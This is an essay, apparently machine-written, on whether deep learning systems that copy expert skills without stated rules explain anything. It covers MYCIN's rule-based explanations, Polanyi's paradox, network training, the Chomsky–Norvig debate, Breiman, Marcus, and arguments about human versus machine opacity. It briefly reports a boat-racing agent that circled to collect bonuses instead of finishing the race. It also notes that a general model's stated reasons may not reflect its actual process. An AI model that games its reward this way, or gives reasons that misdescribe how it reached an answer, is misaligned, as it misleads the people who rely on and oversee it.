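# The limits of deep learning systems that copy expert skills without explaining them

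## How a network learns a skill without being given its rules

Deep learning is a family of methods for training computers to do tasks from examples. Engineers choose a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, collect examples of the task done correctly, and run a procedure that changes the numbers until the function's outputs match the examples. These systems read medical scans, recognise faces, play the board game Go and predict orbits. In most cases nobody, including the engineers, can write out the rules the system follows.

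A stated rule is a short description of how to do a task. A person can read it, apply it to new cases and check it. Critics hold that a system without stated rules copies a skill without explaining it. Their complaint has a history, because an earlier kind of artificial intelligence consisted almost entirely of such rules.

### Expert systems

The commercial success of AI in the 1980s was the expert system, which Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, define as a program that applies substantial knowledge of a particular field to problems. The best-known example is MYCIN, a program for diagnosing bacterial infections and recommending antibiotics. Physicians and computer scientists at Stanford began planning it in 1972. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, called it the "granddaddy" of expert systems in his foreword to a book on the project. He added that MYCIN's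 makers preferred to give that title to DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out chemical structures from mass spectrograms.

MYCIN's medical judgement took the form of about 500 if-then rules. Van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, gives Rule 36 both in the programming language LISP and in English. It amounts to this:

*If the organism is gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and it is anaerobic, then conclude with certainty 0.6 that it is Bacteroides.*

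The gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two large groups, and anaerobic bacteria live without oxygen. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. When the conditions were uncertain, the program multiplied the conclusion's certainty factor by the certainty of the least certain condition. If the laboratory was only 0.8 sure that the organism was anaerobic, the certainty factor for Bacteroides fell from 0.6 to 0.48.

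The program worked backward from goals. To identify an organism, it retrieved every rule that could conclude something about identity and checked the rule's conditions. If a condition was unknown, establishing it became a new goal with its own rules to try. If those rules didn't determine the answer, the program prompted the physician for it.

This way of working made explanations easy to produce. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY instead of answering. The program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It then lists three facts it has already established (gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to live with or without oxygen) and prints Rule 37, under which those facts and an infection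 from outside the hospital point to the family Enterobacteriaceae with certainty 0.8. A second WHY brings up the next goal, the organism's identity, and the rule that links the two goals. The physician can also type HOW to see how the program established any of the listed facts. For the oxygen requirement, the program cites Rule 27. For the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

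Users could even ask why MYCIN had not drawn a particular conclusion. In one of van Melle's examples, a user asks why the program ruled out streptococcus. The answer gives the rule that could have identified streptococcus and the condition that failed, that the organism had to be a coccus (a round bacterium).

The program drew all these answers from a record of the goals it had pursued and the rules it had tried, which were the same rules that had produced the diagnosis. But Scott and colleagues add that printing a rule explains a decision only if the rule's content adequately shows why the program made that decision.

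The weak point was acquiring the rules. Van Melle reports that a medical expert ordinarily stated a piece of knowledge in English and a programmer translated it into LISP. Formulating the rules was difficult because medical decisions have many aspects, the rule format had to stay simple, and experts new to the system had trouble with its backward reasoning. Some of them came to feel that writing rules had made their own decisions more consistent. The team also worked on software that would let physicians enter rules directly, and found the job much easier when the expert was correcting a particular mistake, since the new rule then had to fit the case at hand. Still, 500 rules covered one small area of medicine, and every extension required more sessions with experts, who often could not say what they based their decisions on.

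Builders of expert systems came to call this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. In 1986, two researchers planned a workshop on the subject for about 40 specialists and received about 120 papers. Bobrow and colleagues, who reviewed several projects that year, warned that expectations of the technology had become unrealistic.

### Polanyi's paradox

The bottleneck was partly organisational, but it also came from the nature of skill. In the 1960s Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell." His first example was that people can pick out a face they know among a million others, but usually cannot say how they do it. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* (Smith, 2003) connects his remark with the hunches and informed guesses that go into scientific discovery.

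Tacit knowledge is what a skilled person can do but cannot fully put into words. Polanyi offered an explanation for this in a 1962 article. He argued that people know the features of a face only by relying on them while attending to the face as a whole, and that turning full attention to a single feature destroys the meaning it had as part of the whole.

People easily perform many tasks that nobody can program, because nobody can state the steps. The economist David Autor named this problem Polanyi's paradox in 2014. It helps explain why computers could diagnose blood infections and play good chess decades before they could reliably tell a cat from a dog.

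A machine learning system can learn a skill from examples even when nobody can state the rules. People who cannot say how they recognise a cat can still label pictures of cats, and the web eventually supplied millions of such pictures.

### Training, step by step

The basic method for tasks like these is supervised learning. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes its parts in order. Reading handwritten digits is a standard exercise that illustrates all of them.

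Training starts with examples, each of which pairs a grey image, 28 pixels by 28, with a label from 0 to 9. MNIST, the usual collection, has 60,000 pairs for training and 10,000 for testing. The computer stores each image as a list x of 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel.

Engineers then fix the form of the function. A simple network with one hidden layer is

f(x) = W2 s(W1 x + b1) + b2

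and the formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The network multiplies each of the 784 pixel values by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called a bias. It does this 100 times over with 100 different sets of weights, so that the result is 100 numbers. W1 is the table of those weights and b1 the list of biases. The function s then acts on each of the 100 numbers separately. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined by s(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The 100 results are the outputs of the hidden units, or neurons. W2 and b2 combine them by further weighted sums into ten scores, one per digit, and the highest score is the network's answer. Without s the two steps would collapse into a single weighted sum of pixels. Deep networks nest the same step many times.

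At the start, the weights are random and the answers are no better than guesses. A loss function measures how wrong they are. For a digit reader, engineers usually convert the network's ten scores into probabilities that add up to one, then define the loss as the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct digit. The loss is 2.3 when that probability is 0.1 and about 0.1 when it is 0.9. Training aims to reduce the average loss over the training examples.

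Gradient descent brings it down. For each weight w the procedure computes how fast the loss L would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

The factor η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For instance, the model f(x) = wx has one weight, w, and might be trained on a single example in which x is 2 and the correct output is 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2, the squared error is 16, and the slope of the error with respect to w is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, w rises to 1.8 and the prediction to 3.6, and the squared error drops to 5.76. Further steps move w towards 3. Training a network means doing this for all the weights at once, many thousands of times, generally on small batches of examples.

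Finally, the engineers run the network on the test images, which they did not use in training. A good result suggests that the network has learned more than the training pairs themselves. Stein and Raidl note that after a bad result, engineers change settings such as the learning rate or the number of units and train again. People choose the examples, the form of the function, the loss and the settings, but nobody enters a description of a seven.

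### What the finished network contains

The digit reader is small, with 79,510 parameters. It has 78,400 weights between its 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, and another 1,000 between the hidden units and the 10 outputs. The remaining 110 parameters are biases, one for each hidden unit and output.

An engineer can print every weight in the network and, with enough patience, recompute any of its answers by hand, but none of the weights is a stated rule. Van Melle describes a MYCIN rule as a single chunk of medical knowledge, which the team could add or delete without drastically affecting the rest, and any microbiologist could dispute Rule 36. Weight number 40,000 multiplies the brightness of one pixel on the way to one hidden unit. Nobody can dispute it on its own, because its effect on the answer depends on the other 783 pixels and on later weights. Whether the weights together amount to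 a rule that a person could state is an empirical question, and inspecting them one at a time will not answer it.

ReLU units allow a more exact picture of the whole function. For example, a network with one input x and two units, s(x) and s(x − 1), can combine them as f(x) = s(x) − 2s(x − 1). Below 0, both units give zero, and so does f. Between 0 and 1, only s(x) is active, and f rises with slope 1. Above 1, both are active, and f falls with slope 1. The graph has three straight pieces joined at two corners.

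The digit reader has the same structure in 784 dimensions. Each hidden unit has a boundary, the set of images for which its weighted sum is exactly zero. The unit is active on one side of the boundary and outputs zero on the other. A hundred boundaries can divide the space of possible inputs into as many as 2^100 regions, or about 10^30. Within each region the same units are active, so the whole network reduces to a single linear formula, f(x) = Ax + b. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, concludes that networks are literally sophisticated curve fitters. Training shifts and tilts the linear pieces until they fit the data. To illustrate this, he trained a small network on 262,144 points from an artificial landscape with a central peak and a crater to one side. The network's surface is recognisably the same landscape, made of flat facets.

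In a sense, the digit reader follows exact rules, one for each region. An engineer can write down the formula that applies to any particular image. It consists of ten weighted sums over 784 pixels, 7,850 numbers in all, and it holds only for images in the same region. A seven with a slightly different slant may fall under another formula. No one could check a list of these formulas or learn to read digits from it.

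### Kinds of opacity

A system is opaque to a person who cannot tell why it gives the output it gives, so opacity is always relative to somebody. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) quotes a 2009 definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. These are all the parts of the process that bear on knowledge of the result.

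In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studied the social effects of machine learning at Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity that call for different remedies. The first is secrecy, as when a bank knows how its scoring system works but keeps the details private. Disclosure would solve this. The second is readers' lack of training. Even when code is public, most of the people it affects cannot read it, so they need either education or an expert on their side. The third is the scale and form of the computation, which does not proceed in steps of the size or kind that people reason in. The digit reader shows that this third source can remain without the other two. Its weights can be public and a first-year student can follow the mathematics, but people still cannot tell from the weights why it took a particular 4 for a 9.

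Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is shallow when only the people subject to a decision do not know what the system does, standard when the analysts do not know either, and deep when the analysts could not possibly find out. Whether a network's opacity is standard or deep depends on what research can find out about it.

Training is itself opaque, which Stein and Raidl treat as a separate problem. A network's designers could log every weight at every step, yet they do not fully understand the behaviour they observe. Stein and Raidl attribute this to training's sensitivity to the random initial weights and the training data, and to the way its updates feed back into later updates. They compare the effect of the initial weights to that of a ball's exact position on the peak of a gable roof, where a tiny difference decides which side it rolls down. Since removing these properties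 would fundamentally change how networks learn, they suggest that some of the opacity may be irreducible.

Systems built from explicit rules can also be opaque because of their scale. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that thousands of intersecting rules, like those that govern welfare benefits, can be too much for a human mind to follow even though a person wrote each one.

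### Accounts of the process and justifications

Someone who asks why a system produced an output may want a true description of how the system arrived at it. Or they may want a justification, meaning reasons that support the output, whether or not the system used them to reach it. Müller gives the example of a person whose credit card application a computer has rejected. The applicant wants reasons, rather than only a list of causes, and wants to know whether those reasons are good.

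In the late 1970s William Clancey built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, and he was surprised at how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. His paper *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to patients less than 8 years old. MYCIN could accurately cite this rule to explain a step, but it didn't contain the reason for the rule, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The experts had left the reason out because it stays the same from patient to patient, so they didn't need to go through it each time. But a physician needs to know it in unusual cases, such as when a patient has a dangerous infection that no other available drug will treat and the physician must weigh that danger against discoloured teeth.

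Clancey found similar gaps in the order of MYCIN's questions. The program tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so it might have asked about alcoholism before steroids only because somebody had typed in one rule before the other.

A justification can be persuasive and lead to correct diagnoses even though it is false. Medical students used to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. According to Clancey, biological research has discredited that explanation, though the sign is a good one and the story still helps people remember it.

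A physician could at least follow MYCIN's accounts of its process. The record of a trained network's arithmetic is also a true account, but nobody can read it as a line of reasoning. It is often easier to justify a network's output than to explain how the network produced it. A radiologist can point to a suspicious mass on a scan that a network has marked as cancer. That may be an excellent justification of the output, but it is no evidence that the network responded to the mass.

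### Narrow and general systems

The critics first had in mind narrow systems, which perform one task or a small family of tasks, such as a network that reads chest X-rays or AlphaGo, the program that beat a top-ranked Go player in 2016. Today's leading models are general. Developers train a foundation model on broad data, much of it text, and then adapt it to many tasks. They still use loss functions and gradient descent, but the model has vastly more parameters, which are no easier to interpret. Unlike the digit reader, a general model can give a fluent answer when a user asks for its reasons, but that answer may or may not describe the process it used.

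Findings about one kind of system should therefore be applied to another with care. Rystrøm and colleagues sort the systems that governments use into hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic ones. MYCIN would count as hand-coded and the digit reader as a black box. In their sample of recent, highly cited research on public administration, 41% of the papers drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support.

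## The case against: copying a skill does not explain it

The critics of deep learning include linguists, psychologists and AI researchers, and they do not all object to the same thing. Most of their arguments share a form, however:

1. The system reproduces a competence.
2. It yields no stated rule for that competence.
3. Without a stated rule, people cannot predict where the system will stop working, carry its skill to new tasks, correct it or learn from it.

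Critics conclude that the system copies a skill and explains nothing about it. The digit reader clearly fits their premise about stated rules. The rest of their argument is more open to dispute, and the critics disagree among themselves about how competent the systems are.

### Chomsky and Norvig on what counts as success

At a 2011 MIT symposium, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked the linguist Noam Chomsky about the move towards learning from huge amounts of data (transcribed in Language Log's *Keynote Panel*). Chomsky answered that much of this work defined success in a way that was new in the history of science, as "approximating unanalyzed data." Someone who videotaped bee swarms at length and ran statistics on the tapes, he said, could predict the next swarm better than bee scientists do. The scientists wouldn't care, because their experiments aren't meant to make that kind of prediction.

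A year later Katz (2012), in *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*, recorded Chomsky making the same complaint about his own field, linguistics. Chomsky argued that better statistics can approximate the whole archive of *The Wall Street Journal* more and more closely without teaching linguists anything about the language. In his view, science since Galileo has looked for principles in idealised cases, such as frictionless planes, and added the complications afterwards.

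Chomsky thus grants that such methods can predict well, though at the symposium he also said that many attempts to apply statistical models to language had failed. He doesn't reject statistics, but argued that it succeeds when researchers combine it with known properties of language. In 1955 he suggested that a listener could find word boundaries by tracking how predictable the next sound is, since predictability should drop where a word ends. Charles Yang, a former MIT student, later showed that in English this method mostly finds syllables. It finds words much better with the added constraint that each word has a peak of pitch or stress.

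Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, had already replied to the symposium remarks in 2011 in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He agreed that nobody can understand a model by inspecting billions of parameters one at a time, but said people can study where it succeeds and fails, and how its performance changes with more data. He also questioned how sharply trained models differ from scientific theories. Newton's law of gravitation, F = G m₁m₂/r², contains a constant, G, that physicists had to estimate from noisy measurements, so in a sense the law is a trained model with one parameter.

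Norvig's spelling example shows that a rule people can read and apply can still be wrong. He checked "I before E except after C", which generations of schoolchildren have used, against a trillion words of English text. "I before E" alone gives the right order 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers the accuracy to 75%, because words like *science* and *species* make CIE almost three times as common as CEI.

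Norvig also tested one of Chomsky's best-known arguments. In 1957 Chomsky observed that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although English speakers had never encountered either sentence. He took this as evidence that the statistics of past usage could not distinguish them. Norvig trained a crude statistical model on books published between 1800 and 1954, and it assigned the grammatical sentence a probability about 10,000 times higher than the reversed one.

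That result counts against Chomsky's view of what statistical learners can do. It doesn't bear on his claim that a good predictor may teach people little, which another of Norvig's examples helps clarify. When the justices of the US Supreme Court meet, each shakes hands with every other, so n justices make n(n − 1)/2 handshakes. A table can give the same information, from 0 handshakes for one justice to 36 for nine. Norvig regards the formula and the table as the same theory, because they agree in every case that can arise with nine seats. But he accepts that the formula is more useful if Congress adds a justice, because it gives 45 handshakes for a court of ten, which the table doesn't cover.

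AI researchers often describe this as the difference between fitting a function and building a model. Suppose a program learns from kitchen records how long to boil an egg of a given size. If all the records come from towns at sea level, the program will undercook eggs in the mountains, because the records don't show how altitude affects cooking time. A cook who understands the mechanism, that heat sets the egg and that water boils at a lower temperature in thinner air, can work out that eggs need longer in the mountains without having boiled one there.

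### Breiman's defence of the black box

The statistician Leo Breiman had already argued the opposite in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He divided his profession into two cultures. Statisticians in the larger one, 98% of the profession by his estimate, assume that a fairly simple formula plus random noise generated the data, then estimate the formula's coefficients and draw conclusions from them. Those in the other treat nature's mechanism as unknown, look for any function that predicts well, and judge it on data set aside for testing. Norvig thought this second culture was Chomsky's real target.

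Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from a stated formula are about the formula, and may be wrong about nature if the formula fits badly. Even a good fit may still not show which variables matter. A researcher who wants the best equation using five of 30 variables has about 140,000 combinations to choose from. Many will usually have errors within 1% of the lowest, and each will suggest that different variables matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about the same events. He also found it in networks, where training a small one 100 times from different random starting weights produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on the test data.

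Breiman also thought that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict. He gave decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest builds 50 or 100 such trees, each with some randomness, and takes a majority vote. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. On one collection of printed letters, a single tree misclassified 12.4% of the test cases and a forest misclassified 3.4%.

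One of Breiman's medical examples counts against the premise that people cannot learn from an opaque system. The data covered 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables for each, and the task was to predict who survived. Logistic regression, a standard method with readable coefficients, was wrong 17.4% of the time, and variables 7 and 11 appeared most important from its coefficients. When Breiman ran it with only those two, the error rose to 22.9%. The opaque system, a random forest using all the variables, had an error of 12.3%. To find out which variables the forest depended on, he shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the patients left out of each tree's training data and counted the extra mistakes. Variables 12 and 17 mattered most, and a forest using either one alone had an error of only 14.3%.

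So the forest gave better information about the disease than the readable equation did, although nobody could follow how its trees voted. But knowing that variable 12 predicts survival doesn't tell a doctor why it does, or whether changing it would help the patient. Chomsky could accept the whole result and still say the explanation was missing.

### Marcus on what networks fail to learn

In *Deep Learning* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten concerns about the technique. Chomsky objected mainly to what researchers count as success, whereas Marcus doubts that the systems are as competent as they appear.

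One of Marcus's examples is Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. DeepMind had trained a network to play it at a very high level, and a popular video described the system as realising that digging a tunnel through the wall was the best strategy. Marcus objected that the network had no concept of a wall or a tunnel. Researchers at the company Vicarious had tested a successor to the system on slightly altered versions of the game, such as one with the paddle at a different height, and it failed. Robin Jia and Percy Liang found a similar weakness in reading tests. When they added a distracting sentence to each passage, the average accuracy of 16 models in answering questions about the passages fell from 75% to 36%.

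Marcus traces many such failures to one weakness, which he demonstrated in the 1990s with a simple task. He trained small networks to return whatever number they received, f(x) = x, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled even numbers they hadn't seen but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, a network would return 14.

The network, trained on even numbers, fails on odd ones because gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the weights attached to the last input digit multiply zero in every training example and keep their random starting values. The correct last digit of the output is also always 0 in training, so the network learns to produce 0 there regardless of its input. Given 1111 (15), it outputs 1110 (14). Adding more hidden units or layers made no difference.

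The even numbers alone don't show that the network was wrong, because they fit both "return the same number" and "copy every digit except the last, and make that one 0." People strongly favour the first rule. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to infer some patterns over others when the data fit several, and Marcus's networks had a different bias from ours.

The example supports the claim that a skill can stop abruptly outside the training data, but it also shows that the claim about prediction is too strong. Anyone who knows how these networks learn can predict the failure on odd numbers without extracting a stated rule from the weights. Chomsky did much the same in the 1950s for Markov chains, statistical models that choose each word from a limited number of preceding words. He pointed out that they cannot reliably make a verb agree with "she" if enough repetitions of "ever" separate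 them. A test set also predicts average accuracy on similar cases quite well, as Breiman emphasised. It is harder to predict what a large network will do with cases that differ from its training data in ways nobody has thought to check.

Opacity is only one of Marcus's ten concerns, and he writes that it might not matter if systems are robust and self-contained enough. He worries more about systems that engineers want to build into larger ones, where they need to find and repair faults. He cites Norvig, Chomsky's opponent, who notes that machine learning lacks the transparency of ordinary programming and is harder to debug. The MYCIN team could change a single rule, whereas engineers can correct a network by training it on more examples, which is harder to confine to the fault. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) lists the loss of earlier abilities among the known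 effects of retraining on new data.

Another concern is that learning only from examples leaves out knowledge people already have. Polanyi's paradox is a good reason to learn from examples only when nobody can state the rules, as with recognizing faces. Marcus describes a network that learned from images to predict how towers of blocks fall, with no physics built in, although Newton's laws were available. Similarly, a pharmacist can state the rule against giving tetracycline to young children in a sentence, while a network that learned only from prescriptions would need many records to learn it and might still link it to the wrong feature of the patients.

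Expert knowledge and learning from data can work together. In the 1970s Breiman had to predict whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum. He looked up the known signs of chlorine, turned them into 1,500 yes-or-no questions, and let an algorithm choose among them using 25,000 compounds. The resulting decision tree was 95% accurate on other compounds. Marcus also wants to combine the two, and compares deep learning to a power screwdriver, a good tool for some jobs.

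### Breadth without a stated rule

Marcus wrote about systems that each did one task, and he thought some abilities were beyond them. He argued that they needed thousands or millions of examples, whereas a person can learn what a "schmister" is from one sentence defining it as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. He knew of no attempt to use deep learning to answer questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.

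Today's foundation models can apply a new definition from a single sentence, and a user can type in the rule about tetracycline. The same model can write software, translate and work on mathematics. Training still takes far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but developers now do most of this training before a user brings a task. The premise that a skill without stated rules cannot carry over to new tasks is false for these models.

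Fortune (2023) quotes Chomsky's view that ChatGPT and similar programs belonged to a "prehuman or nonhuman phase of cognitive evolution", and that true intelligence lies in "the ability to think and express improbable but insightful things." Recent AI work in mathematics meets that standard. Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* discusses AI results from the summer of 2026 in several areas, including quantum games and group theory. Henry Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) discusses one of these results, which concerned a problem he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student.

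However, a system can have broad abilities and still be hard to predict. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, notes that researchers know some regularities, such as that more computing power tends to improve performance. These regularities hold only in closely related settings, unlike the law of gravity, which applies to both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit. He also describes the models' abilities as jagged, because models that solve research problems in mathematics have ranked 9.11 above 9.9.

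### A proof with no account of its discovery

In November 2026 AI systems settled a question about the determinant and the permanent, two quantities with similar formulas. For a table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have longer formulas, with more than six billion terms for a 13-by-13 table. Mathematicians have a shortcut for the determinant that avoids writing out the terms. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. This conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP. VP contains the families of polynomials that can be computed with a polynomial number of these operations, and VNP is a wider class that includes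 the permanent.

Progress had been slow. The result that most excited Aaronson that summer was a lower bound of order n² log log n for an n-by-n table, only slightly more than the number of entries. Then, on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of the full conjecture. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes Anthropic's proof as a 70-page paper by an internal research version of its model Claude, with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Three independently written checkers accepted it, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

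A proof is a complete justification. People who want to rely on this one must check that the formal statement in Lean means the same thing as the conjecture, but they needn't trust the model or know anything about its weights, because the checker would reject any invalid step.

However, the proof doesn't record why the model tried this approach, what it abandoned, or how training enabled it to find such arguments. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that the two companies' proofs differ in approach. Both fully justify the same theorem, but neither shows why the systems took different approaches. Human mathematicians often cannot say where their ideas came from either.

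This case undermines the premise that people cannot learn from a system unless someone can state the rule behind its skill. How the model finds proofs is opaque, but the proofs are written arguments that others can study and use. RBC-Ukraine adds that researchers need time to work out where the new methods apply, which they would also need after a human breakthrough. Root.cz reports that many recent results draw on a shared framework from the geometry of tensors, so the methods may well carry over to other problems.

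### Where the critique still applies

We can trust the proof because we can check it without relying on the system. Most outputs of narrow systems have no comparable check. A network that reads chest X-rays may return only a probability of disease, and the doctor has to decide before a biopsy or the later course of the illness can confirm it. A credit score is even harder to check, because a rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay the loan.

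The original critique still applies almost in full to systems like these. They do one task, yield no stated rule, and can fail when the equipment or the population changes. Breiman's methods may show which inputs they depend on, and engineers can retrain them, but a doctor still can't tell from either step whether today's patient is one of the cases the system gets wrong. Failures in medicine and in Go show that such cases can surprise experts. Chomsky's objection applies most clearly to a network that predicts orbits, since its forecasts may be excellent even if it has learned nothing like Newton's law.

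The critique is narrower for general models, because they apply skills to new tasks and people can learn from what they write. But nobody can tell from a model's weights which hard problem it will solve next or which easy one it will get wrong. This unpredictability matters a great deal when the answer is advice about a patient or a loan, and less when a user can check the answer.

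## The case for accepting skill that cannot be explained

Defenders of opaque systems point out that people act every day on advice that doctors and bank managers don't explain. They argue that a skill can be real and safe to rely on even when nobody can state the rules behind it, and that critics demand explanations from machines that human experts have rarely provided.

### Knowing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the classic case in the 1940s, writing about human skill. He argued that people can act intelligently without first consulting a rule. Consulting a rule is itself something people do well or badly. A chess player who remembers a list of maxims still has to pick the one that suits the position. If every intelligent act needed a rule before it, picking the maxim would need a further rule, picking that rule would need another, and the player would never move. Ryle called the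 ability to act intelligently without a prior rule "knowing how", as opposed to knowing that something is true.

In *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, Gillies (2024) argues that neural networks which translate or recognise images provide knowledge how, and that their performance is evidence of it, as it is for people. The argument applies Ryle's examples to neural networks. A witty person makes good jokes and spots bad ones but has no recipe for them. A boy learning chess recites the rules at first, and later may follow them so easily that he can no longer state them. Ryle thought that practice usually came first, and that writers such as Izaak Walton on fishing and Mrs Beeton on cooking extracted the principles afterwards, mainly for beginners. To find out whether someone can play the piano, we ask them to play a piece, not to state a theory.

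Ryle's regress argument shows that rules cannot precede every skilled act, but it leaves open whether other people need rules or reasons to judge the act. Gillies contrasts knowing how with "knowledge with a rationale", which someone can back with an explicit argument. A judge who convicts a defendant needs knowledge with a rationale, because an appeal court may challenge the reasoning. Gillies doubts that deep learning can generally supply it.

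### How well people know their own reasons

Defenders answer that the reasons people give for their actions are less informative than they seem. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often misreport why they did something. In one of their own studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet none mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only heard an experiment described tended to guess the same reasons that participants gave. They inferred that people often explain their actions using common beliefs about what motivates people, without observing their own thinking.

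*Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) adds evidence from patients whose surgeons had disconnected their brain hemispheres to control seizures. Researchers can show an instruction such as "get up and walk" to the right hemisphere alone. The patient gets up. When asked why, he answers with the left hemisphere, which handles most language but did not receive the instruction, and may say he wanted a Coke from the kitchen. People with intact brains do something similar in studies of choice blindness. In one study, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice and justified a choice they had not made.

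Such explanations are justifications, and they may be good ones, but they don't necessarily describe the process. Buckner argues that people commonly confuse justification with process in humans, then fault networks for keeping the two separate. He calls the underlying bias anthropofabulation, the habit of measuring other minds or machines against an inflated picture of human performance. Psychologists have shown this bias when comparing species, for instance by testing children on a caregiver's lap but chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas.

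The same bias affects other complaints about AI. OpenAI once trained a network to score points in a boat-racing game, and it kept steering the boat in circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. Critics took this as a sign that the network didn't really understand the task. But Buckner notes that people playing *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned a little experience. These players had found a flaw in the game's scoring, and nobody thinks they misunderstood the game.

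Nisbett and Wilson's evidence doesn't show that people are always wrong about their reasons. The shoppers had no good reason for their choice because the stockings were the same, but a surgeon explaining why she operated may have good reasons to give. Buckner argues for a fair comparison between people and machines, though he allows that there may be good grounds for demanding more of machines.

### Is there a double standard?

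Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, turned this comparison into an argument about policy. Someone deciding on a loan may rely heavily on the first few seconds of meeting the applicant and on whether the applicant is well dressed, but will explain the decision in a few sentences about one decisive factor. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but think it should take the same form as human explanations. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which we explain behaviour by the beliefs and aims that would make it reasonable. On this view, a bank should tell a rejected applicant which facts counted against the application, but should not have to describe how the network works internally.

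In three experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found that participants demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, separates the argument into two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if so, the demand for more transparency is mistaken. Hill attacks the second. A person and a network could be equally opaque but in very different ways. We have long experience of how tired, hurried or prejudiced people go wrong, and institutions have adapted with second opinions and appeals. A network's mistakes may follow a pattern that nobody has learned to expect. Evidence that hiring managers misreport their reasons could also justify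 asking more of them, rather than less of AI.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for machines. One of their examples is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people. A program that controlled the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the program pushed the nose down. Explaining this from the intentional stance, by saying that the program "believed" the plane was pitching up, doesn't help an engineer prevent the next crash. The engineer needs to know that the design depended on a single sensor. They add that people can redesign algorithms far more easily than brains, and so bear more responsibility for what algorithms do.

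The Boeing program was conventional software, however, and engineers could find its weakness by examining the design. The design of a neural network specifies its layers and its training, and doesn't contain a statement of what it learned. Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument applies to networks directly. They imagine one that finds dogs in pictures by means of a feature like

x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ / x₂³

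where each x is the value of a pixel. Nobody can translate this quantity into a belief about dogs. If a network depends on many such features, it cannot meet even the modest standard that Zerilli and colleagues propose, because it has no reasons of the human kind to report. How often real networks are like this is a question for research on their internal workings.

### Holding people to their reasons

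The best reply to the claim that people are as opaque as deep learning systems accepts most of the psychological evidence for it. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, points out that people who give a reason also commit themselves to it. Suppose a recruiter tells an applicant that she rejected him for lack of experience, but she made up this reason afterwards. If she then hires someone with less experience, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid that, she has to start treating experience as important, and her explanation becomes a better guide to her later decisions than it was to the first one.

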